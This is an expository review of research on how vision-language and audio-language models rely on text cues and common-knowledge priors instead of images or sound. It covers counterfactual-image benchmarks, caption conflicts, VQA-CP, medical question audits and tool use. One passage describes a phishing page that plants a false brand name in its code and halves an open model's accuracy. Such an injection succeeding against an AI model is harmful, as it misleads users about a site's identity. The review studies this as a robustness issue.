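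The sixteen models include two commercial ones from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%. Developers have since released stronger models. These scores come from runs with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average.

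### One question, three pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents ViLP, a benchmark that asks each of its 300 questions about three generated pictures. One picture agrees with common knowledge and the other two contradict it. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with a sphere, a cube and a torus. The usual version of the test also states the common fact first, in this case that soccer balls are typically spheres.

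| | Contradicting pictures, fact stated (%) | Contradicting pictures, no fact (%) | Agreeing pictures, fact stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 56.0 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o without the pictures | 0.0 | 0.2 | 92.3 |

The last row shows that GPT-4o got almost none of the contradicting items right without the pictures. Nearly all its correct answers to those items when it had the pictures must therefore have depended on them.

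Stating the common fact lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on the contradicting pictures, but unexpectedly raised the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about ten points. Luo and colleagues suggest that stronger models use the fact to identify which property the question is about.

ViLP asks for one-word answers, so a longer reply can be marked wrong even when its content is right. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% on the contradicting pictures with the fact stated, mostly because it wrote long replies. Counting long replies with the right content as correct would raise its score to 45%.

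### Whether the model had the evidence

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested whether a model that gives the usual leg count still retains evidence of an extra leg. They trained an image generator to redraw the original pictures from the image vectors in the last layer of three small VLMs. The generator was trained only on ordinary pictures, so it had not learned to add legs. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn animals.

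The altered count was visible in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures, depending on the model, but the same models answered almost no questions about these animals correctly. This agrees with Vo and colleagues' finding that a probe could read leg counts from image encoders with 95% accuracy.

So the models had kept the detail showing the extra legs. But people counted the legs in this experiment, and the language model may still have been unable to count them from the same detail.

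*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) had three models answer each question eight times. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher than with a single attempt. The paper concludes that the evidence was available but suppressed. However, eight attempts would also raise this chance for a model that was guessing.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models can use what they see, in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They tested counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations, and put solved examples in the prompt before each question, half with ordinary pictures and half with altered ones. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to see, so Qwen must already have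 had much of the ability it needed.

The examples helped less where counting was difficult. They raised accuracy less for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. For 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is no familiar answer, the examples sometimes lowered accuracy. Some wrong answers on altered pictures therefore come from expectation and others from poor counting.

Whether a model answers from the picture or from general knowledge also depends on the property in question. In WhatIfVis, Li and colleagues' benchmark of 3,049 altered pictures, each question appears twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it and answer from general knowledge. Whichever instruction they received, six small models tended to answer questions about counts and relative weights from general knowledge, and questions about colours and sizes from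 the picture. When asked for the usual colour of a watermelon's rind, one model answered "red" because the picture showed a red one. The colour result fits Golovanevsky and colleagues' finding that models usually described blue strawberries correctly. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also traced answers such as "rainbow", given for a bearskin hat that would normally be black, to the image patches that showed the strange colouring.

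WhatIfVis counts a pair as correct only if the model follows both the instruction to use the evidence and the instruction to ignore it. The six models averaged 14.7%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, because the scoring only compared the probabilities of two answers for each instruction. The models scored below chance because they often preferred the same answer under both instructions. When a sentence stating the same unusual fact replaced the picture, the average rose to 43.4%. Nearly all of the difference came from the instruction to use the evidence, which the models followed 73.9% of the time for sentences and 45.7% for pictures. They were equally good at ignoring sentences and pictures. Li and colleagues treat the sentence result as an upper limit rather than a fair comparison, because the sentence states the answer and the picture requires interpretation.

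### When a caption disagrees with the picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between images and accompanying text. For each of several thousand questions about images, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the correct answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A third condition paired the question with an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

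The researchers first asked each model for an answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. Where the two differed, they recorded which answer it gave when it had both. Their *text preference ratio* is

TPR = text answers / (text answers + image answers).

The table shows results with the misleading descriptions.

| Model | Photographs, image alone (% correct) | Photographs, with misleading text (% correct) | TPR for photographs (%) | TPR for maths problems with figures (%) |
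|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 70.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 84.2 |

The ratio omits answers that match neither source, which can make a model look more robust than it is. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B have similar ratios for photographs, but misleading text lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points and Qwen2-VL-7B's by 35.

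These models are now old, but the danger remains. In another of Deng and colleagues' tasks, a model had to identify the brand on a web page from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site can put a false brand name in the code. A false name reduced the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall.

Deng and colleagues call the general pattern of favouring text over images "blind faith in text". In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) suggest instead that models favour text because it often provides stronger evidence. A caption can state clearly that the sky is grey, while a small model may be unsure what a picture shows.

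They describe a model's choice with the formula

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π.

Here s is the log-odds in favour of the text's answer, so the model follows the text when s is positive. The prior π is the same quantity when the model has only the question. The term e_T is how far the text alone moves the log-odds, and e_V is how far the image alone moves them. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much each kind of evidence counts when both are present.

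Suppose the prior is neutral, the text alone favours its answer by 400 to 1 (e_T = 6.0), and the image alone favours the other answer by 20 to 1 (e_V = −3.0). If the model gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1, s is 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6, and the model picks the text's answer with a probability of about 65%, even though it gives images more weight.

To test the formula, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced random words in the texts. They set the weights using cases where at most one input was damaged, then predicted the choices when both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in s for three of the four small models tested and 69% for the fourth. A rule that the model follows whichever input it is more confident about did much worse.

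Models can still underuse images. Xie and Alanwar also varied the reliability of both inputs, but compared each model with an ideal observer that weighted the inputs according to the model's own error rates. All six models relied more on the image when it deserved more weight. However, their average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the images worst were also the furthest below the ideal.

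### Preference and ability

How often a model follows the picture when it conflicts with the caption measures the model's preference, not its vision. A model could answer every question correctly from either the picture or the caption alone, yet always follow the caption when the two disagree. It would score zero on this measure despite perfect vision. A second model with worse vision could follow the picture in most conflicts only because it reads captions badly, and it would rank higher.

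Measuring a model's ability to use each input requires questions on which the inputs don't conflict. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. They kept a question as a visual item only if a strong model answered it correctly from the image alone and from the image and caption together, but wrongly from the caption alone. They selected text items by the same rule with image and caption swapped. The filtering removed about three quarters of the candidates. Human checkers confirmed that about 97% of a sample could be answered from only one input.

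A caption in a visual item therefore contains nothing that should change the model's answer. The *distraction rate* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the image alone but wrongly when the caption is added. Among seven open models, it ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. These rates are far below many of the text preference ratios, which suggests that most of the harm in *Words or Vision* came from text that offered a specific wrong answer. However, *Words or Vision* tested different models on different questions.

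The distraction rate counts only the right answers that captions made wrong. Captions also corrected some wrong answers, so a model's overall accuracy can fall by less than its distraction rate.

Images hardly ever distracted models from the text items, but those items were so easy that every model answered at least 99% of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with harder questions from existing benchmarks. Of the seven models, two were then more easily distracted by text, four were more easily distracted by images, and one showed no clear difference. Models tended to be distracted from the input they were worse at reading, so the preference for text in other studies may partly reflect which task was harder for the model.

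### Is it a mistake to trust the prior?

Almost every dog in an ordinary photograph has four legs or appears to. If a model thinks it can see a fifth, it may be more likely to have misread a shadow or another dog's leg than to have found such a rare animal. Bayes' rule shows when this is a reasonable conclusion:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the visual evidence.

Suppose one animal in 10,000 has a fifth leg, and the visual evidence is 100 times as likely if the animal has five legs as if it has four. Before considering that evidence, the odds of five legs are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 100 gives about 1 to 100, so the chance of five legs is about 1%, and "four" is a much better answer than "five".

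Now suppose the picture comes from a test in which half the animals have an extra leg. The prior odds of five legs are 1 to 1, so the same visual evidence raises them to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. A model that answers "four" in both cases is behaving sensibly with ordinary photographs but failing the test, and it has not been given any information about which case applies.

The usual reply is that the question is about this image, not animals in general, and that a clear image should provide much stronger evidence than 100 to 1. If three details each favoured five legs by 100 to 1, and their errors were independent, together they would favour it by a million to one. Even with the original odds of 1 to 9,999, the chance of five legs would then be about 99%. People have the same general expectations about animals and still scored 97.5% on Alzahrani and colleagues' altered pictures,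 so those pictures evidently contain enough evidence for a good observer. On this view, expecting only one animal in 10,000 to be unusual doesn't justify the models' errors, which occur because the models either extract too little evidence from a clear picture or give it too little weight.

Telling a model that unusual images are common partially tests the two positions. If the model fails only because it reasonably expects ordinary images, a warning should remove most of the errors. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. The models may not have known how to act on the warning, but it is hard to explain such a small gain by a reasonable expectation of ordinary images alone.

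Wang and colleagues' examples had a much larger effect. Half of them showed altered pictures, so they may have worked partly by changing the model's prior. That would also explain why the largest Qwen3-VL model became about 6 points less accurate at counting legs in ordinary pictures, where relying less on the usual count lowers accuracy. But the examples also made the task clearer, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to a changed prior. Vo and colleagues found no benefit from examples of altered animals, and some reasoning models' replies included doubts that the examples were valid.

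Results from pictures with a part removed call for more caution. The models Alzahrani and colleagues tested gave the usual count for about two thirds of these pictures, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A missing leg is weaker evidence of an unusual count than an extra one, because in real photographs one leg often hides another. The pictures were meant to make clear that the leg was absent, but a model trained on ordinary photographs might still answer as if it were hidden.

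Even when "four" is the most probable answer, it may be the wrong response for the user. In the first calculation, the image raised the chance of a fifth leg from 0.01% to 1%. Someone screening photographs of newborn calves for deformities would want to know about that increase, and a model that always gave the most likely answer would miss every such case.

### Designing a fair conflict test

Each altered image needs an unaltered version that is otherwise the same. If the altered pictures come from an image generator and the ordinary ones from a camera, a drop in accuracy could be due to the generator's style. Wang and colleagues avoided this by putting the ordinary pictures through the same generator and the same checks. As with image swaps, the two pictures should go in separate conversations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing them side by side often helped models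 notice a changed count, but could push models further toward the expected answer when asked whether an object was present.

People should answer the same questions as the model, at the same image size. Their individual scores are a fairer comparison than a majority vote. If people often disagree about an altered picture, the model's error on it is weak evidence that it ignored the image.

The test also needs a version with no familiar answer to recall. For leg counting, this could be a set of plain bodies with two to six lines attached, drawn at the same size and with as much overlap as the animals' legs. Wang and colleagues included abstract pictures of this sort for each of their tasks. Together with the matched pairs, they allow a tester to interpret a low score:

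| Unaltered images | Altered images | No familiar answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model reads the property from the image |
| High | Low, mostly the expected answer | High | Expectation outweighs evidence that the model can use |
| High | Low | Low | The model can't read the property reliably, and memory supplies the answers for unaltered images |
| Low | Low | High | The model doesn't recognise the subject or misunderstands the question |

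The third row is the reason to include edits that change the count by more than one. If a model answers "four" for a dog with seven legs, a miscount is an unlikely cause. If its answers for seven legs vary between five and eight, it is probably counting inaccurately.

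## Whether weak perception shows when the text cues stop working

Models often score lower on new data than on the benchmarks where they did well. A common explanation is that text cues had been hiding weak perception. The explanation has three steps:

1. Cues in the text raise a model's score.
2. The model reads images less well than that score suggests.
3. When the cues stop working, the score falls for this reason.

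No-image tests and text-only models trained on benchmark questions support the first step. They can't establish the second, because a model that could have guessed an answer may still have read it from the image. The third step is even harder to establish, because new data usually differ from the old in several ways.

### Changing which answers are common

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) changed the text cues without altering the images. They grouped the questions in the VQA dataset by their opening words and correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white". They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set.

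The result was VQA-CP, where "CP" stands for "changing priors". In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. Both sets contain the same kinds of photographs. About 95% of the test answers are also among the 1,000 most common training answers, though in training they answer different questions.

The table compares designs trained and tested on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset with the same designs trained and tested on its reorganised version.

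| Model | Ordinary version (%) | Changed answers (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 | 23.3 |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.1 |
| The same network with the image added | 51.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA competition | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

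The falls are large, but their size is weak evidence about vision, because the question-only network, which sees no images, also fell by 27 points. Comparing each model with that network is more useful. MCB's lead over it grew slightly, from 16.7 points to 20.4, so the images helped MCB at least as much after the change as before. Adding the image to the simpler network raised its score by 8.6 points before the change but only 3.8 after, so its original score overstated how much it could use the image without the cues.

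VQA-CP also makes the cues misleading instead of removing them. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, which is worse than chance. A model with fairly good vision can fail this way. Suppose "yes" was four times as common as "no" in training, and a picture favours "no" by 3 to 1. A model that combines the two sensibly will answer "yes", at odds of 4 to 3. If both answers had been equally common in training, it would have answered "no" for the same picture.

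### A test that rewards guessing the opposite

Researchers soon designed methods that scored much better on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method could score better without using images any better. Answers that are common in training are usually rare in the test, so a model can improve its score by avoiding them.

To demonstrate this, they built deliberately useless methods. One picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. Another ran an ordinary network and discarded its highest-scoring answer. They tested each method on VQA-CP and on 8,000 questions held back from the VQA-CP training set, where the answers common in training were still common. "Other" questions have answers that are neither yes or no nor a number.

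| Method | Yes/no, usual answers (%) | Yes/no, changed answers (%) | Other, usual answers (%) | Other, changed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.5 | 43.0 | 55.7 | 44.0 |
| Same network, preferred answer struck out | 44.1 | 82.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Random answers, favouring rare ones | 55.4 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The random method beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best published score was 72.8%. It also scored highest on questions about numbers.

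Two common practices had concealed the problem. VQA-CP came without a validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. They also checked performance on ordinary questions only after retraining on the original dataset, where opposite answers are more evenly balanced and avoiding common answers lowers accuracy less. Teney and colleagues recommend testing a single trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on the "other" questions, which are much harder to answer with a trick.

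The ordinary network lost 36 points on yes/no questions and 12 on the others. Both tests used the same trained network, so differences in training can't explain either drop. The 12-point drop is probably the better indication of how much the network had depended on familiar answers.

### Rare answers in ordinary data

In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark, GQA-OOD, without an artificial reversal. They took GQA, an existing dataset whose questions come from detailed annotations of photographs, left its training set unchanged, and sorted its test questions into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls. Within each group, they counted an answer as rare if it appeared no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

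LXMERT, the best model tested, scored 57.7% when a common answer was correct and 49.8% when a rare one was. A network given only the questions scored 34.8% and 24.0%. These gaps are much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, but they widen as the definition of "rare" becomes stricter. For the rarest answers, accuracy was about 30 points below the models' overall scores. LXMERT also made the expected mistake of giving a common answer when a rare one was correct. It did so on 25% of these questions, and on 42% under the strictest definition.

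Methods that had improved scores on VQA-CP did not help here. The method with the highest VQA-CP score, 52.0%, scored 32.2% on rare answers, ten points lower than the same network without it.

They also tested whether stronger cues in training make the problem worse. They trained one network on GQA's usual training set, which partly balances the answers, and others on equally large parts of the raw set, which doesn't. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% with the usual set and 59.8% with the raw one, but on the rarest answers it was 24.6% and 18.3%. The test questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but the raw training data differed in more than the strength of the cues.

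The strongest evidence for the three-step explanation comes from a network with "perfect sight", which received the annotators' list of objects in each photograph instead of the image. It learned from the same unbalanced questions as the other models, but its accuracy hardly changed as answers became rarer. So unbalanced questions alone were not enough to cause the other models' fall in accuracy. The fall seems to require poor visual information as well, which leaves a model to fall back on the common answer.

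However, the list of objects removes more than one difficulty. A blue rose may be harder to recognise than a red one because the encoder has seen few of them, and with the annotations the network doesn't have to recognise it. GQA's questions also come from these annotations, so the annotations are unusually well suited to answering them. The experiment shows that better visual information would prevent most of the errors on rare answers, but not what was wrong with the original information.

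### Medical questions with altered cues

Researchers can test newer models in a similar way without retraining them. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered medical questions that pair a short case description with an image. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

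They then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 still scored 37% to 38% when the image was removed, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer.

To find out what allowed the guessing, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the 175 questions.

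| Options | Without image (%) | With image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Same options in a different order | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| All four wrong options taken from unrelated questions | 20.0 | 90.9 |

After the options were reordered, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Changes that small could be due to chance, although reordering lowered every model's accuracy somewhat when the image was missing.

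Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to chance, so its earlier success had depended on the particular set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose by almost 25 points, whereas the third step predicts that it would fall once the cues were removed.

The new options also made the visual task easier, because telling a rash from a fracture takes less skill than telling two rashes apart. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 could extract enough from most of these images for a rough diagnosis, but not whether it could make the finer distinctions in the original questions without help from the options.

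In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on learned pairings between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

The scores after the change are evidence that the models used the images. Before the change, GPT-5 chose a wrong option at most 16.7% of the time. If the image had no effect on its answers, it would have chosen the newly correct option no more often than that. It chose that option 51.7% of the time, so the new image must have changed its answer in at least a third of cases.

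### Tests with little to guess from

If text cues hide weak perception, models should do badly on simple visual tasks whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. Several benchmarks test this.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on seven visual tasks that are easy for people. The models had to say, for example, whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross and which letter in a word is circled. Their average accuracy was 58.1%.

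Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues wrote new questions instead of using any from the internet, which reduces the chance that a model had memorised the answers. GPT-4o did very well in early trials on opticians' charts, where each symbol stands alone, but it had trouble when shapes touched or overlapped. Probes could recover the answers from the image encoders, so the researchers attribute the failure to how the language model uses that information.

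*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) points instead to the image encoder, which in most open VLMs at the time was CLIP. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP represented almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, represented differently. They inspected each pair, wrote a question about the visible difference and gave credit only if a model answered correctly for both pictures. Every model they tested, including GPT-4V, did poorly on the resulting benchmark, MMVP.

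Because of how MMVP selects its pictures, any model that uses CLIP will have some difficulty with them. A low score confirms that those models have blind spots, but it doesn't show how often the blind spots affect ordinary pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates in Zhang's blurring experiment suggest that smaller models have since become fairly good at the individual questions, though those rates count each picture separately instead of in pairs.

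Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of skills in *BabyVision*. They started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development and collected 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, including mazes, tangled lines, hidden differences and stacks of blocks. They rejected pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. About two thirds of the questions have no answer options, which makes the answers hard to guess.

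When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On a subset of 20 puzzles, Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than the average six-year-old. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. (Twenty points on this subset is four puzzles, and all the children came from one school.)

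Chen and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the models turning shapes into words. In one example, Gemini described the route of a line through a tangle and switched to a different line at a crossing. But Gemini scored 83.3% on one of the line-following tasks, where most of the other models scored close to zero.

Scores have since risen sharply. Later in 2026, Moonshot AI published a comparison of its model Kimi K3 with other models, which appears on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page and in ProPakistani. With a Python tool, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, Kimi K3 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.8, the lowest in the comparison, 81.2%. The best score is within four points of the adults' score, so the January results no longer describe what a frontier model can do on these puzzles when it can run code.

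### What code and image tools change

A model with a Python tool can crop and enlarge a picture, raise its contrast or count pixels of a given colour. On ZeroBench, a set of very difficult visual puzzles, Python raised the share of them that Claude Fable 5 solved at least once in five attempts from 23% to 46%. On MMMU-Pro, where general knowledge matters more, it raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 86.5%.

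Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests what models do with such tools on 161 tasks about scientific images. A model gets credit for a task only if it solves it in all three attempts. In the results of 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

Part of the remaining 36% consists of tasks the model solved on some attempts but not others, which the strict scoring counts as failures. GPT-6 Astra solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, which implies an average single-attempt accuracy of roughly 67% to 71%. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three quarters at least once, but its strict score was only 45% because its answers varied more between attempts.

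One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint spot in a small image (412 by 409 pixels) of a gel, which separates proteins by size. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, viewed the result and gave the correct range of 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code to measure the spot's height against the scale and calculated about 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and drew its own reference lines, but answered 50–70 kDa, apparently because it measured from the printed label "22" beside the spot instead of from the spot.

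Enlarging a picture spreads its existing detail over more patches without adding new detail. If patches are 14 pixels wide, a mark 7 pixels across fills half the width of one patch. After a fourfold enlargement, it spans the width of two patches. If a model fails without tools and succeeds with them, the problem may have been the size of the image the encoder received.

Measuring with code has a larger effect on what we can infer. The program returned the position of Claude's spot as a number, so the decisive evidence reached the language model as text. Artificial Analysis even includes a section on models that interpret the images without native vision. A high score with tools therefore shows that the whole system can get the evidence out of an image, but not that the model could read the image directly. The score is still enough for anyone who will use the system with the same tools.

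Low resolution is unlikely to have caused Grok's error, because Grok had used tools to enlarge the region and check it repeatedly. It measured the label, which was the wrong thing to measure, so more measurements of it would not have helped.

Current models still have trouble with specialised images, with or without tools. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Chartography, a test of professional graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. Errors on such charts can come from missing specialist knowledge or faulty calculation as well as from perception.

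### Other reasons for a lower score

Removing text cues from a test often makes it harder in other ways too. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about space and distance in realistic pictures. Taking away the answer options lowered every model's performance by around 10% to 25%, and the best model scored 40.9% without them. The drop may partly reflect the loss of a cue, but removing the options also prevents lucky guesses and requires a more exact answer. People scored only 64.9% without the options, so many of the questions were hard even for good observers to answer, or hard to mark fairly.

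Low resolution is easier to rule out, because the models still did poorly when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues varied the size of their pictures and the thickness of the lines.

A model may also fail a test because it never learned the skill the test requires. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, used sets of photographs that differ only in where the objects are, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. A version of BLIP that came close to human accuracy on the VQA dataset scored 56% on these. It could no longer rely on how the objects are usually arranged, which fits the three-step explanation. But Kamath and colleagues also found that a widely used dataset of captioned images contains little reliable information about spatial relations. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* attributes part of the problem to CLIP-style encoders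 and to flattening the grid of image patches into a sequence. Either the training data or the model's design would make it bad at spatial questions even if it had never encountered a text cue.

Failures of reasoning need a separate control. *SPHERE* (2024) tested models on questions that require several steps, then repeated the questions with the correct answers to the intermediate steps supplied. On questions about moving objects, the largest Llama 3.2 model rose from 55.3% to 74.0%, so many of its errors came from those earlier steps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose only from 54.1% to 55.4%, apparently because it couldn't use the supplied answers.

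Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested models on pictures of two unrelated objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. The pictures cover every combination of objects in both orders, so general knowledge gives no clue to which is on the left. The models did eight tasks on each scene, first with the picture and then with a two-sentence description instead. The table shows the results for two small open models on four of these tasks.

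| Task | Idefics2, picture (%) | Idefics2, description (%) | Llama 3.2, picture (%) | Llama 3.2, description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true or false? | 95 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 85 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Choose a relation that does not hold | 43 | 86 | 44 | 85 |
| Name the objects: "The ___ is to the left of the ___" | 39 | 88 | 26 | 96 |

Llama 3.2 scored 98% on the second task, so it could tell left from right in the pictures. It could also usually find a false relation in a description, scoring 85%. But when it had to do both, it scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither weak perception nor weak reasoning alone explains this. Khemlani and colleagues did not change the pictures between tasks, so a tester who used only the third or fourth task would have badly underestimated what the model could see.

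### A comparison that isolates the lost cue

To attribute a drop in performance to lost text cues, a tester has to keep the visual task the same and vary only the cue. To find out whether the cue was hiding a weakness that appears with unfamiliar images, the tester needs at least four tests, using familiar and unfamiliar images, each with and without the cue.

The earlier formula, g + (1 − g)π, gives the model's accuracy. Suppose a model reads 80% of familiar images correctly (g = 0.8) but only 50% of unfamiliar ones (g = 0.5), for example because they come from a different camera. The questions are yes/no, and the expected answer is right 87% of the time with the cue (π = 0.87) and 50% without it (π = 0.5). The last row adds a misleading cue of the kind used in VQA-CP.

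| Text cue | Familiar images (%) | Unfamiliar images (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 97.4 | 93.5 | 3.9 |
| None | 90.0 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| Misleading | 82.6 | 56.5 | 26.1 |

The model's ability to read images falls by 30 points in every row. With a helpful cue, its score falls by less than 4, so a tester would hardly notice the problem. Weak perception hidden by a cue shows up as a larger fall in score without the cue than with it.

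Many comparisons between an old benchmark and a new one remove the cue and switch to unfamiliar images at the same time. In this table, that is the change from the top left (97.4%) to the middle right (75.0%). Losing the cue on familiar images accounts for 7.4 points of the 22.4-point fall, and the unfamiliar images account for the other 15. A tester needs the 90.0% score, for familiar images without the cue, to separate the two effects.

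To show that the cue weakened the model's perception, as the modality-shortcut account of training predicts, researchers also need to compare two models trained on the same images, one with the cue in its training questions and one without. They then test both models without the cue.

VQA-CP comes close to comparing the top and bottom rows for familiar images, because it changes the answers but keeps the same kinds of photographs. GQA-OOD makes a similar comparison with milder, natural differences, although objects with rare properties may also be harder to recognise. The two training sets in GQA-OOD come close to comparing models trained with stronger and weaker cues. The plain shapes used as controls for counterfactual animals also remove the cue, and the comparison is fair if the shapes are equally hard to count.

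BabyVision, VIALS-AA and the tests with circles and lines measure how well a system handles certain images. They have no matching version with a helpful text cue, so a low score can't be attributed to the loss of text cues. The chest X-ray audit covered a second hospital but didn't vary the text cues. None of these studies varies both the cue and the kind of image while keeping the visual task fixed.

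The driving questions of Kulgod and colleagues are the closest example of a text cue hiding weak perception. Replacing the wrong options that gave away the answer lowered accuracy with the video, and training the image encoder as well recovered most of the loss. The original options had evidently allowed a high score with an encoder that was not good enough for the task. The new options may also have been harder to tell apart, and the researchers would have needed a different kind of footage to test how the two models coped with changed conditions.

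## The same problem with sound, video, sensors and robot instructions

A network comes to rely on whichever input reduces its error soonest. That can be text, but it can also be a robot's camera or a car's speedometer. The tests described so far still work with these inputs, but each kind adds its own pitfalls.

### Questions about sound

An audio-language model takes a recording and a question about it. One question in the MMAU benchmark asks for the source of "the moo sound", which anyone can answer without listening. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eight such models on three benchmarks with and without the recordings. They also tested the text-only language model that each audio model was built from.

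| Benchmark | With sound (%) | Without sound (%) | Original language model (%) | Advantage over chance kept without sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 42 |

Foo and colleagues put chance accuracy at 25% to 26% on all three. That is probably too low for MMAR, because *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) reports that 17.1% of MMAR's questions have only two options. If the rest have four, chance accuracy is about 29%, and the models kept only 18% of their advantage over chance.

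Without sound, most of the audio models scored higher than the language models they came from. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU, against 45.5% for its original language model. Its training on sound apparently also taught it how such questions tend to be answered, so the original language model is too weak a control.

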